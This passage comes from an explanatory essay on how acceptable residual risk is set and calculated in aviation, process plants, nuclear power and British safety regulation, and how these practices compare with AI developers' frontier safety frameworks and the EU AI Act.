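which just meets the limit for catastrophic failures. If the main system fails ten times as often, the backup may be out of action only one time in 10,000. The FAA's guidance asks manufacturers first to eliminate unnoticed failures where practical. For the rest, it generally accepts a failure rate multiplied by the time between checks of at most 1 in 1,000. A backup that fails once in 100,000 hours therefore needs a check every 100 hours. The same calculation would suit the database agent's backup job.

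### Software without a failure rate

Aircraft safety analyses contain failure rates for valves and sensors, but usually none for software. The JAA considered it infeasible to assess how many software errors, or what kinds, remain after development and testing. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini noted that the one-in-a-billion requirement excluded software faults. These faults matter more as computers take over more of an aircraft's functions.

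Regulators instead ask for development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and code. They expect more of this work when the possible effects of a failure are worse. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, has five levels, from A for software that could cause a catastrophe to E for software with no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives, compared with 26 for level D.

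At level C, for example, tests must run every statement in the program. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. If a program allows reverse thrust only when the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever, testers have to change the wheel signal alone and then the lever alone.

DO-178C contains a warning, quoted by Daniels and Tudor, against treating a level A program as one with a known failure rate of one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini (2014) explain that assurance consists largely of examining things such as requirements and specifications, while a failure rate describes what happens when a program runs repeatedly. Strigini (2025) recalls that in the 1980s, when Airbus's sales talk cited one catastrophic failure in a billion flights, Littlewood asked how anyone had turned that requirement into a claimed fact.

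Regulators disagree about whether careful development is enough. According to Daniels and Tudor, the European regulator EASA will not accept it as the only protection against an error that causes a total loss of flight controls. EASA has promoted dissimilar software written by separate teams, but says it doesn't require this. Daniels and Tudor doubt the benefit because Knight and Leveson's separately written programs failed together, and because a mistake in the shared requirements would affect every team's software. In 2022, the FAA and EASA were still trying to resolve their differences.

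### Safety integrity levels in process plants

The standard IEC 61508 sorts the shutdown systems of chemical plants and refineries into four safety integrity levels (SILs) by their probability of failure on demand. Systems that work continuously, or that face frequent demands, have limits per hour:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Reliability per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
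| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 90–99% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 99–99.9% | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 99.9–99.99% | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 99.99–99.999% | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A system that is 95 percent reliable falls within SIL 1, the lowest level. A safeguard that stops exactly 99 percent of threats would also be in SIL 1, though at the top of it, because SIL 2 requires a failure probability below 1 in 100.

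The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) is a workshop on simplified formulas for working out these probabilities. The simplest applies to a single device whose failure nobody notices until the next test. If it fails λ times a year on average and workers test it every T years, its probability of failure on demand is about

λT / 2.

A valve that fails once in 50 years and is tested yearly has a 2 percent chance of failing during the year. If it fails, it stays out of action until the next test, half a year on average, so it is unavailable about 1 percent of the time. Testing it twice a year would halve that.

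Suppose the plant installs two such valves, either of which can stop the flow. If they fail independently, both are out of action about (λT)² / 3 of the time, or 1 in 7,500, which would meet SIL 3. If a shared cause accounts for 10 percent of each valve's failures, that fraction rises to about 1 in 900, and the pair reaches only SIL 2.

These formulas cover random hardware failures. A level of integrity also has to cover systematic failures such as software faults, according to the IEC (2022), which publishes the standard. IEC 61508 therefore recommends development practices for each level and, unlike aviation's standard, also accepts statistical estimates of software reliability. But in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that users of the standard still didn't agree on what following a level's recommended practices proves about the finished system.

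### One layer-of-protection calculation

To decide which level a shutdown system needs, engineers commonly use layer-of-protection analysis, which follows a single branch of an event tree and assumes that the layers are independent. The equipment maker ABB gives an example in which a distillation column ruptures and causes a fire:

| Step | Chance that the sequence continues | Frequency per year |
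| --- | --- | --- |
| The steam control loop fails | – | 1 in 10 |
| Three factors of 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| The pressure relief valve fails | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million |
| The safety shutdown system fails | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million |

In examples like this, the three factors of 1 in 10 typically stand for a robust process design, an operator's response to an alarm, and the chance that somebody is close enough to get hurt. The engineers can't count the control loop as a layer, because its failure started the sequence. If the alarm uses the same broken sensor as the control loop, they can't count the alarm either, and the estimated risk is ten times higher.

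The engineers also need to check whether the last two layers can fail together. Suppose that a blocked pipe disables both the relief valve and the shutdown system's pressure sensor in 1 of 1,000 emergencies. The blocked pipe alone would then cause a fire once in 10 million years, ten times as often as the table shows. Both rates are too low to measure from any plant's record, so the engineers have to look for such pipes on the drawings and on site.

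The company can also start with the fire rate it tolerates and calculate how reliable the shutdown system must be. Suppose it tolerates this fire once in 100 million years. Without the shutdown system, the fire would happen once in a million years, so the system may fail at most 1 time in 100, which is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. If the company tolerated the fire once in 10 million years, a system that failed 1 time in 10 would be enough.

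### Nuclear targets and the accident record

Nuclear engineers set separate limits for damage to the reactor's core and for large releases of radioactivity, which usually happen only if the containment around the reactor also fails. In 1988, the group that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency on safety proposed that existing plants should have less than one severe core damage accident per 10,000 years of operation, and future plants less than one per 100,000 years. It also proposed that large releases requiring a quick response outside the plant should be at least ten times rarer than core damage.

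In the US, the NRC uses similar figures when owners ask to change a plant. Its guide, first issued in 1998, refers to 1 in 10,000 a year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 a year for a large early release, meaning one that begins before people nearby can leave. The NRC linked these figures to its goals for the risk of death among a plant's neighbours.

If each of the world's roughly 440 power reactors were exactly at the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, one would suffer core damage about every 23 years.

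The industry has accumulated roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation, during which the limit would allow for two damaged cores. Three major accidents damaged five: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000 and reactors failed independently, the chance of five or more would be only about 5 percent. But one tsunami led to all three meltdowns at Fukushima. Counting accidents instead gives three where the limit allows for two, and the chance of at least three is 32 percent. (A wider count that included partial melting in early and experimental reactors would look worse.)

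Large releases fit the target less well. At 1 in 100,000 a year, the expected number in 20,000 reactor-years is 0.2, but there were two, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. The chance of at least two at that rate is less than 2 percent. Chernobyl's reactor had an unusual design without a Western-style containment, and its accident happened before the 1988 proposal. Excluding Chernobyl leaves one large release, and the chance of at least one is about 18 percent. The record suggests that the world's reactors as a group did not meet the release target, but it is weak evidence about any particular modern plant. It also can't confirm the core damage frequencies below one in a million a year that some vendors calculate for new reactors.

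Fukushima also showed that estimating risk for one reactor at a time, as analysts usually had, could miss what happens when several on the same site need help at once. The company had prepared the plant for a tsunami of about 6 metres, but the one that hit was about 14 metres high and flooded the emergency generators of several reactors. In 2008, the company had calculated that a wave of up to 15.7 metres was possible, but its managers asked for further study and did not raise the defences, a decision that more careful calculations of pump and valve failures would not have corrected.

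### What makes the numbers useful

Targets let design teams work separately, and a calculated risk helps owners compare alternatives. Under the NRC's guide, a plant owner who wants to test a generator less often can calculate how much this would raise the frequency of core damage. The commission regards an increase of less than 1 in 1,000,000 per year as very small. It will consider an increase of up to 1 in 100,000 per year if the plant's total stays below 1 in 10,000 per year. However small the increase, the owner must also keep adequate safety margins and defence in depth.

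Engineers can also use the calculations to find a plant's weak points. The Reactor Safety Study's estimate of total risk may have been unreliable, but its list of the main risks was valuable. It included small coolant leaks and human error, which both played a part in the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, coolant escaped, and operators who misunderstood the situation reduced the emergency cooling.

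After the study's reviewers asked for an analysis of accident precursors, the NRC began a programme that estimates how close reported incidents came to core damage. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid and left only a thin inner lining. No accident had happened, but analysts later estimated that the plant's condition had given it about a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage over the preceding year, which is 60 times the figure of 1 in 10,000.

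Operating data can also quickly show that an estimate is wrong. Boeing had estimated that a battery on its 787 would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, batteries failed on two aircraft within ten days, when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two or more failures in that time would have been at most about 1 in 20,000. After investigating, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended that regulators make sure manufacturers identify and justify their assumptions, data and methods when they introduce new technology. The FAA included guidance on this with its 2024 rule.

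According to Vincent, aviation had no systematic process in 2021 for checking whether the assumptions in a safety assessment remain valid throughout an aircraft type's life. Investigators may reopen the assessment after an accident or incident, but he wants manufacturers to test its assumptions continuously against data from aircraft in service.

Reporting failures also helps to limit their number. Bishop, who worked on the bound for doubtful reliability claims, models how many failures and accidents to expect when engineers fix software faults in service. In the simplest case, a program has ten faults, and engineers remove each one from the whole fleet after its first failure. Those faults can then cause at most ten failures, however long the fleet flies. If other protections prevent 99 out of 100 failures from causing an accident, the expected number of accidents is at most 0.1. These limits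 hold only if crews report every failure and engineers find the cause before it recurs and fix it without adding new faults.

Slow change makes that record more informative. Airlines fly the same aircraft types for decades, and a manufacturer that modifies one must assess whether the old safety analysis still applies. The rules change slowly too. A working group recommended consistent criteria for unnoticed failures in 2010, EASA adopted them in 2020, and the FAA followed in 2024. The drawback is that this delay left a known gap in US rules for years. But an AI developer that replaces its models every few months has much less time to learn from each one.

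### The assumption behind the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how one assumption can invalidate an assessment that uses the right classes and limits. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, a false reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

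Boeing had classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would recognise the problem, counter the movement and, if necessary, switch off the motor that moved the tail. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but without simulating the sensor fault that triggered MCAS. That fault also shook the control column and set off warnings about speed and altitude, so real crews had to make sense of several apparent problems at once.

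The classification depended heavily on the assumption about crews. Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that a sensor fails once in 100,000 flight hours. If crews always respond correctly, the failure is classed as major and just meets the limit for that class. If 1 crew in 100 does not, the same sensor causes a catastrophe once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the limit of one in a billion. Crews would have to fail no more than 1 time in 10,000 to meet that limit. Even then, the design would break the single-failure rule, because one faulty sensor could start the sequence.

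There was evidence that crews would respond differently. According to a congressional committee's 2020 report, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. US guidance assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, another crew had faced the same fault, switched off the motor and landed safely.

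After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 fatal accidents over its lifetime. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came about three months after the estimate. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors, activate only once per event and leave pilots enough control to override it.

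The US Congress responded in 2020 with a law that requires clearer documentation of how systems can fail and how quickly pilots respond. Under the FAA's 2024 guidance, manufacturers should verify that the crew will get a warning, recognise it and have a reasonable chance of acting in time. The FAA still doesn't consider it feasible to put a probability on crew error. If specialists judge that the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the manufacturer may assume that the crew acts correctly, so the crew's miss rate in the calculation remains zero.

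## Deciding how much residual risk is acceptable

Aviation regulators calculated their limit of one in a billion, but they started from a decision that new aircraft should be no more dangerous than old ones. If they had wanted flying to become ten times safer, the same calculation would have given one in 10 billion. Calculating how much risk remains and what it would cost to reduce it can't settle whether people should have to live with that risk, because the answer depends on what they get in return and whether they had any choice.

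British regulators have been unusually open about how they make this decision. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. Until then, most people had treated the subject as a matter for experts. HSE responded by publishing *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988, and revised it in 1992. It distinguishes tolerable risks from acceptable ones. People accept a risk if they are willing to take it more or less as it is. They tolerate a risk if they live with it for some benefit, trust that somebody is controlling it, and want it reduced further when possible.

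### Comparison with everyday risks

One way to choose a limit is to look at the risks people already run. HSE gives these approximate figures:

| Hazard | Annual risk of death |
| --- | --- |
| Five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend | 1 in 100 |
| Work in the riskiest jobs of risky industries such as mining | 1 in 1,000 |
| Traffic accidents | 1 in 10,000 |
| Gas fires and explosions at home | 1 in 1 million |
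| Lightning | 1 in 10 million |

The regulator based its limits on comparisons like these. Hardly any large group of British workers ran an annual risk of death above 1 in 1,000, so it set that as the most any such group should have to tolerate. It judged that the limit for a member of the public living near a hazardous plant should be at least ten times lower, which gives 1 in 10,000. That happens to match the annual risk of dying in traffic.

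One objection to these comparisons is that a climber chooses to climb, while the neighbours of a chemical plant may have had no say. HSE agrees that people expect risks imposed by others to be much lower, which is one reason for the factor of ten. The same comparison can also justify any number of new risks. If 100 new technologies were each as dangerous to everyone as traffic, together they would add a 1 in 100 risk of death a year, which is about the average yearly risk of death from all causes over a lifetime. Comparisons are still useful for showing scale, as long as somebody also tracks the total risk.

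### Fixed limits on individual risk

In 2001 the regulator set out a general version of its approach in HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. It divides risks into three bands, according to an individual's chance of being killed in a year:

| Band | Workers | Members of the public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable if reduced as far as reasonably practicable | Between the limits | Between the limits |
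| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 1 million |

HSE calls the figures guidelines, not rigid benchmarks. It had already adopted a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for the public for new nuclear power stations, after a later inquiry into a reactor at Hinkley Point. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now regulates British reactors, says it still bases its decisions on the same framework. Companies in other industries also use the 2001 document widely, as Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues note in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. The limits cover the total risk from everything at a site that could kill a person, so a company has to divide them among its hazards before applying them to any single hazard.

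Supporters of a fixed limit argue that fairness entitles everyone to a minimum of protection, however much others would gain from exposing them to more risk. Critics reply that assessors who must prove that nobody exceeds the limit tend to assume the worst case at every step. They say this overestimates the risk, causes needless alarm and makes companies pay for precautions out of proportion to the danger.

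In practice, the limits rarely determine whether a risk is accepted. In 1999/2000 the annual death rate was about 1 in 21,000 in British construction and 1 in 15,000 in mining and quarrying, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. An average can also hide people at much higher risk. The public's risk of death from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, inside the broadly acceptable band, but HSE kept prosecuting landlords who skipped safety checks because their tenants' risk was much higher.

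A limit on individual risk also doesn't account for how many people are exposed. At an annual risk of death of 1 in 10,000 per person, a plant with 100 exposed neighbours would kill an average of one per century, while a product with 10 million users would kill an average of 1,000 a year.

### Weighing costs against benefits

Cost-benefit analysis does count the number of people. The analyst puts a price on each death prevented and recommends a precaution if its benefits exceed its costs. In 2001 HSE used about £1 million per death prevented, or twice that for deaths from cancer. The £1 million figure means that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, so 100,000 people would together pay £1 million to prevent one death among them. It is not meant as the value of a person's life.

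This method helps people spend a limited safety budget well, but it sets no upper limit on risk. At £1 million per death, a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of killing a million people counts as a cost of £1 billion a year. A technology that earned £10 billion a year would pass easily, even if the people who might die received none of the money. HSE addresses this by using cost-benefit analysis mainly within the tolerable band, after fixed limits have ruled out the worst risks, and by weighting the comparison in favour of safety.

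The result also depends on how the analyst values future costs and benefits. HSE discounted them by 6 percent a year but raised the value of safety by 4 percent a year, because people pay more for safety as they get richer. A death prevented in 50 years then counts for about 39 percent of one prevented today. Without the 4 percent annual increase, it would count for about 5 percent. HSE warned that these conventions may need rethinking for effects in the distant future.

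### Reduction as far as reasonably practicable

Within the tolerable band, British law requires companies to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The definition comes from a 1949 case about a coal mine, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that a company must compare the risk with the sacrifice, in money, time and trouble, needed to avert it. The company may refuse a precaution only by showing that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. It must therefore still take a precaution when the sacrifice only slightly outweighs the benefit.

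Suppose a sprinkler system costs £5 million over its lifetime, prevents one death on average and saves the owner £1 million in damage to equipment. HSE's guidance for inspectors of hazardous sites, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, subtracts that saving from the cost. This leaves a net cost of £4 million, four times the value of the death prevented. It is hard to say whether four times is grossly disproportionate. HSE (2025) acknowledges that its guidelines don't define "gross", and HSE says the courts have given little guidance either. At the Sizewell B inquiry, the regulator suggested factors of up to 3 for workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. On those figures, the owner could refuse the sprinklers if they protected only workers, but would have to install them if neighbours faced a high risk.

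Critics also question the legal basis. The trade magazine SHP, in *legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, points out that the 1949 case was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal prosecution, and predates the 1974 act that now governs workplace safety. Defenders of ALARP usually reply that most companies never have to do the calculation. Inspectors start by expecting recognised good practice, such as a guard on a dangerous machine, and in most cases that controls the risk well enough. A purely technological standard would demand the best available protection everywhere, so a furniture factory would have to be as clean as one that makes medicines.

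A new hazard may have no good practice to start from, in which case HSE expects an examination of other options. This is a serious limitation for advanced AI, where the common practice of a few competing companies may be only a few years old and nobody knows whether it is good enough.

### Limits that tighten with the number of deaths

None of these methods handles catastrophes well. If an event killed a million people at random from the world's population once every 125 years, each person's annual risk of dying from it would be 1 in a million, which HSE would call broadly acceptable for an individual.

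Regulators therefore set separate limits on large accidents, often with an F-N curve. The analyst plots F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, against N. The limit is a downward-sloping line on the same graph, so bigger accidents must be rarer. HSE's line passes through one point, which makes an accident killing at least 50 people at a major industrial site intolerable if it is likelier than 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a study of the chemical and oil installations on Canvey Island in the Thames estuary. Ministers judged the risk there just tolerable after safety improvements, and HSE adopted it as a reference.

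Extending the line to other numbers of deaths requires a choice of slope. If the limit halves whenever the number of deaths doubles, then

F(N) = 0.01 / N,

which gives 1 in 10,000 a year for 100 deaths and 1 in 100 million for a million deaths. A guideline for industrial sites in the Netherlands is steeper, F(N) = 0.001 / N². It gives 1 in 10 million a year for 100 deaths, a thousand times stricter than the British line. For a million deaths, it would be ten million times stricter. Neither country's officials designed their lines for disasters of that size, and HSE doubts that its own criterion is valid even for burst dams or crushed crowds.

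The steeper line reflects the view that one accident with 100 deaths is worse than 100 accidents with one death each. A large disaster can overwhelm hospitals and destroy a whole community, and a large enough one could leave nobody to recover. Some people still reject this view because the number of dead is the same.

F-N limits can also fail one plant and pass another that causes more deaths on average. Suppose the only possible accident at one plant would kill exactly 100 people and happens once in 9,000 years. The plant fails the British line, although it causes only about 0.011 deaths a year on average. Another plant lies exactly on the line for every accident size up to 1,000 deaths. It passes, although it causes about 0.075 deaths a year, nearly seven times as many. An analyst should therefore report the expected number of deaths as well. A company could also split its site in two and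 claim the full allowance for each half, so HSE counts everything that one company controls at one location as a single activity.

### From a tolerance to a miss rate

Once somebody has chosen a limit, it is possible to work back to how reliable the defences must be. Let T be the tolerated frequency of the harm per year and n the number of threats. Each threat arises f times a year, and a breach leads to the harm with probability h. If the threats get equal shares, each may have a miss rate of at most

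T / (n × f × h).

Take an operator with 100 threats and three kinds of harm.

For a recoverable data leak, cost is a reasonable guide to the acceptable failure rate. Suppose an operator faces 100 threats, each arising once a year, and every breach causes a leak that costs $50,000, including the harm to customers. If the operator tolerates one leak a year, the defences may miss 1 threat in 100. At 95 percent reliability there would be five leaks a year, costing $250,000, so improving to 99 percent is worth up to $200,000 a year. Improving further to 99.9 percent would save only another $45,000 a year.

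For a harm that kills 100 people, the British line allows 1 in 10,000 a year. Each threat's share is 1 in a million. For a catastrophe that kills a million, the same line allows 1 in 100 million, and each share is 1 in 10 billion. The table shows the highest miss rate allowed under different assumptions about the threats:

| Harm | Each threat arises 1,000 times a year, and every breach causes the harm | Each threat arises once a year, and every breach causes the harm | Each threat arises once in 1,000 years, and 1 breach in 100 causes the harm |
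| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recoverable leak | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | No limit needed |
| 100 deaths | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 |
| A million deaths | 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100,000 |

In the middle column, 99 percent reliability is just enough for the leak. Its failure rate is 10,000 times too high for the harm that kills 100 people, and 100 million times too high for the catastrophe. At 95 percent reliability, each of these multiples is five times larger.

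The right-hand column assumes that serious attempts are very rare and that most breaches do limited damage. On these assumptions, 95 percent reliability is more than enough to keep a harm that kills 100 people within the limit, but 99 percent reliability still leaves a failure rate a thousand times too high for the catastrophe. The operator also depends on the estimates of rarity and damage, which are especially hard to defend when attackers choose their targets.

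No developer could demonstrate a miss rate of 1 in 10 billion by testing, because that would take about 30 billion trials without a miss. Anyone who claims to meet such a limit must show that attempts are rare or that a breach can't do much damage, or else avoid creating the hazard. British law avoids the hazard for a few substances. It bans the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, because HSE could not find control measures that anyone could trust to work.

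### How AI developers state their tolerance

AI companies mostly choose their own risk limits. In 2025, twelve of them published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). Most such measures are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of them into law.

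Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in other industries. One researcher scored most criteria from 0 to 100 percent, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

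The scores were especially low for risk tolerance. Meta did best with 22 percent, followed by OpenAI with 16 and xAI with 13. Most companies describe outcomes they want to prevent, but none gives the probability it would accept:

| Company | Harm described in its framework | Probability accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None stated |
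| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks | None stated |
| Meta | Specific outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud | None stated |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", without a definition | None stated |

These statements give no probability, so nobody can work out a miss rate from them. A company that tolerated 100 deaths, xAI's figure, once a decade could have defences a thousand times weaker than one that followed the British line. No company sets a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a maximum share of attacks that may get through, and almost none describes seeking outside advice or public input on how much risk to tolerate.

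The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. One of the researchers was the lead author of the framework that supplied the criteria. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, also helped G42, one of the companies assessed, write its framework. They judged only the commitments in the companies' frameworks, so a company with good unpublished practices could score badly. But their main finding about tolerance doesn't depend on subtle judgements, because a reader can check whether a document contains a probability.

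### Capability thresholds in place of risk limits

Companies mostly use capability thresholds rather than limits on risk. Each threshold describes something a model might be able to do, and the company plans safeguards to apply if a model can do it. For example, OpenAI has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches it if the company can use it to make a full model generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this would have taken in 2024, and can sustain that pace for several months. Many other thresholds use vague terms such as "meaningful uplift" for attackers.

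In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compared risk thresholds with capability thresholds. A risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of a cyberattack causing a certain amount of damage. They considered risk thresholds more principled, because they refer directly to the harm, but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommended that, for now, companies set risk thresholds, derive capability thresholds from them, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

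The frameworks generally leave out the derivation. A capability threshold doesn't account for how many people will use the model, how many of them are malicious or how well the safeguards work. Two equally capable models can pose very different risks if one has a hundred vetted users and the other a hundred million anonymous ones. The risk from a given capability also changes when attackers become more skilled or computing gets cheaper, but 10 of the 12 companies included almost nothing in their frameworks about monitoring these changes.

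Companies also respond differently when a model crosses a threshold. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that some treat it as a reason to stop development or withhold a release, while others treat it as a reason to move to stricter safeguards. This makes it hard for outsiders to compare the risks companies are willing to take. In aviation, by contrast, the regulator sets the limits for all manufacturers.

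### The dispute over marginal risk

Some frameworks allow a company to judge its model by how much it adds to existing risk. In the version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed, the company said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor had released an equally dangerous model without them, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause. Meta promises to stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario.

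The argument for this is reasonable. If anyone can already download a dangerous model, another company does little to protect the public by refusing to release a similar one, and it may lose customers to a less careful competitor.

But measuring only marginal risk can leave no company accountable for a risk that several created together. Suppose two companies each have a model that would create a 0.5 percent annual chance of catastrophe, and that attackers need only one of them, so releasing both also creates a 0.5 percent chance. Each company can correctly say that its model adds no risk while the other's is available, even though together they created all of it. When each release does add some risk, the total can still grow large. Ten releases that each raise the annual risk by 0.1 percentage points raise it by a full point, although no company considered its own contribution large.

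A limit on the total would avoid this, but no single company can enforce one. HSE faced a milder version of the problem with nuclear power, where the public bears the combined risk of all the reactors. In 1988 it suggested that one considerable accident per 10,000 years from a whole programme of modern reactors would be just tolerable. By 1992 it had gone back to limits for each plant, partly because companies would propose new stations one at a time and nobody knew how safe future designs would be. AI regulators would likewise find it hard to divide a total among models that don't exist yet.

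Competition has since affected at least one company's commitments. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, too late for the evaluation to cover. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

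### What European law requires

Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Van Lier and colleagues explain that, once the article applies, providers will have to ensure that both the residual risk from each hazard and the system's overall residual risk are acceptable. Both tests matter because many individually acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable total.

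The double requirement also seems to limit trade-offs. Traditional risk management sometimes allows one risk to grow if others shrink by at least as much, an approach known as "globally at least equivalent". Under Article 9(5), a provider could hardly use a large reduction in the risk from one hazard to justify an unacceptable risk from another.

Companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models have separate obligations, which they can show they meet by following the EU's 2025 Code of Practice. For each serious risk, the code asks the company to define measurable tiers, based mainly on capabilities, and to justify how it will decide whether the risk is acceptable. The company chooses the criteria itself, but it may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It may express a risk as a word such as "moderate", a position in a grid or a probability.

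The code requires a safety margin. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin should cover errors in the assessment, later improvements in the model and safeguards that attackers get around. If a company's limit is 1 in 10,000 and its estimates could be too low by a factor of ten, it should act when an estimate reaches 1 in 100,000. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave out such margins. They also find little guidance on how to combine an economic loss, a death and a violation of someone's rights into one judgement about the whole system.

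### Arguments for and against numerical limits

The reasons for writing down estimates also apply to limits, and Stelling and colleagues add that outsiders can notice if a developer weakens a stated limit. For example, xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds, and its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for hacking ability. The final framework, published that August, left the thresholds out, which people could notice only because the draft had been specific.

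The main objection to a precise limit is that it is of little use if the risk estimate is a guess. Suppose a company's limit is 1 in 10,000 a year and its experts put the risk between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. The company might report the middle of that range or the most convenient part, but it would be more honest to say it has not shown that it meets the limit. That answer is still useful to a regulator who puts the burden of proof on the company, but it could also keep a useful and fairly safe product off the market for years.

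People can also meet a numerical limit by changing how the risk is measured instead of reducing it. The Hinkley Point inquiry proposed an average limit of 1 in 5,000 for workers at a nuclear plant, but HSE rejected it as a standard because the average depended on which workers the owner counted. Adding office staff would lower the average without protecting anyone. An employer could similarly keep each worker's risk low by regularly dismissing people and hiring replacements. To prevent this, HSE calculates the risk for a hypothetical person with a fixed pattern of exposure. An AI developer could evade its limit by applying it separately to each new version of a model, so a limit covering all its models over a year would be harder to evade.

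Legal penalties can lead companies to avoid setting numerical risk limits. California can fine a large AI developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework. The fines give developers some reason to follow their frameworks, but also a reason to fill them with vague promises, which are harder to break. A regulator could remove that incentive by setting the same risk limit for every developer.

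Even if the number is right and measured honestly, there is still the question of consent, because the people who benefit from a technology are often not the ones who bear its risks. HSE gives the example of a dam, which endangers the people below it but serves others much further away. Van Lier and colleagues argue that whether a risk is justified depends partly on who has the power to accept it and whether those affected can get protection or compensation. Widespread use of a product isn't enough to show that people consent to its risks, because they may lack information or alternatives.

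According to the writer Pearl Buck, the physicist Arthur Compton told her in 1959 that he would have stopped work on the atomic bomb if the chance of it destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who also worked on the bomb, denied that anyone had calculated such odds and said the physicists had shown that it could not destroy the Earth. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, and almost none of them knew about the project. A risk at Compton's limit would have meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues proposed that AI developers calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of an advanced AI system.

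Publishing that probability would tell people what risk others were taking on their behalf, but it wouldn't give them a say. In its study of nuclear risk, HSE left the final weighing of risks and benefits to Parliament and the public. Koessler and colleagues similarly think regulators should ultimately set the risk thresholds for AI. If a catastrophe could cross borders, even a national parliament would be deciding for many people who can't vote in its elections.

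## A residual risk estimate worked from start to finish

A hypothetical company keeps valuable files behind three layers of protection. Its security team has listed 40 attack routes and expects 20 serious campaigns a year, each using one route. Each layer on its own would miss 10 percent of these campaigns. The team wants to know the chance that somebody steals the files in the next 12 months.

If the layers fail independently, a campaign gets past all three with probability 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. Over 20 campaigns, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2 percent.

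Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses have a shared cause (a beta factor of 10 percent), such as a stolen administrator account that can switch off all three layers. The shared cause lets 1 percent of campaigns past all three layers. The remaining misses are independent, so they let through another 0.09³, or about 0.07 percent. Each campaign then has a 1.07 percent chance of success, and the chance of a theft within the year is 19 percent.

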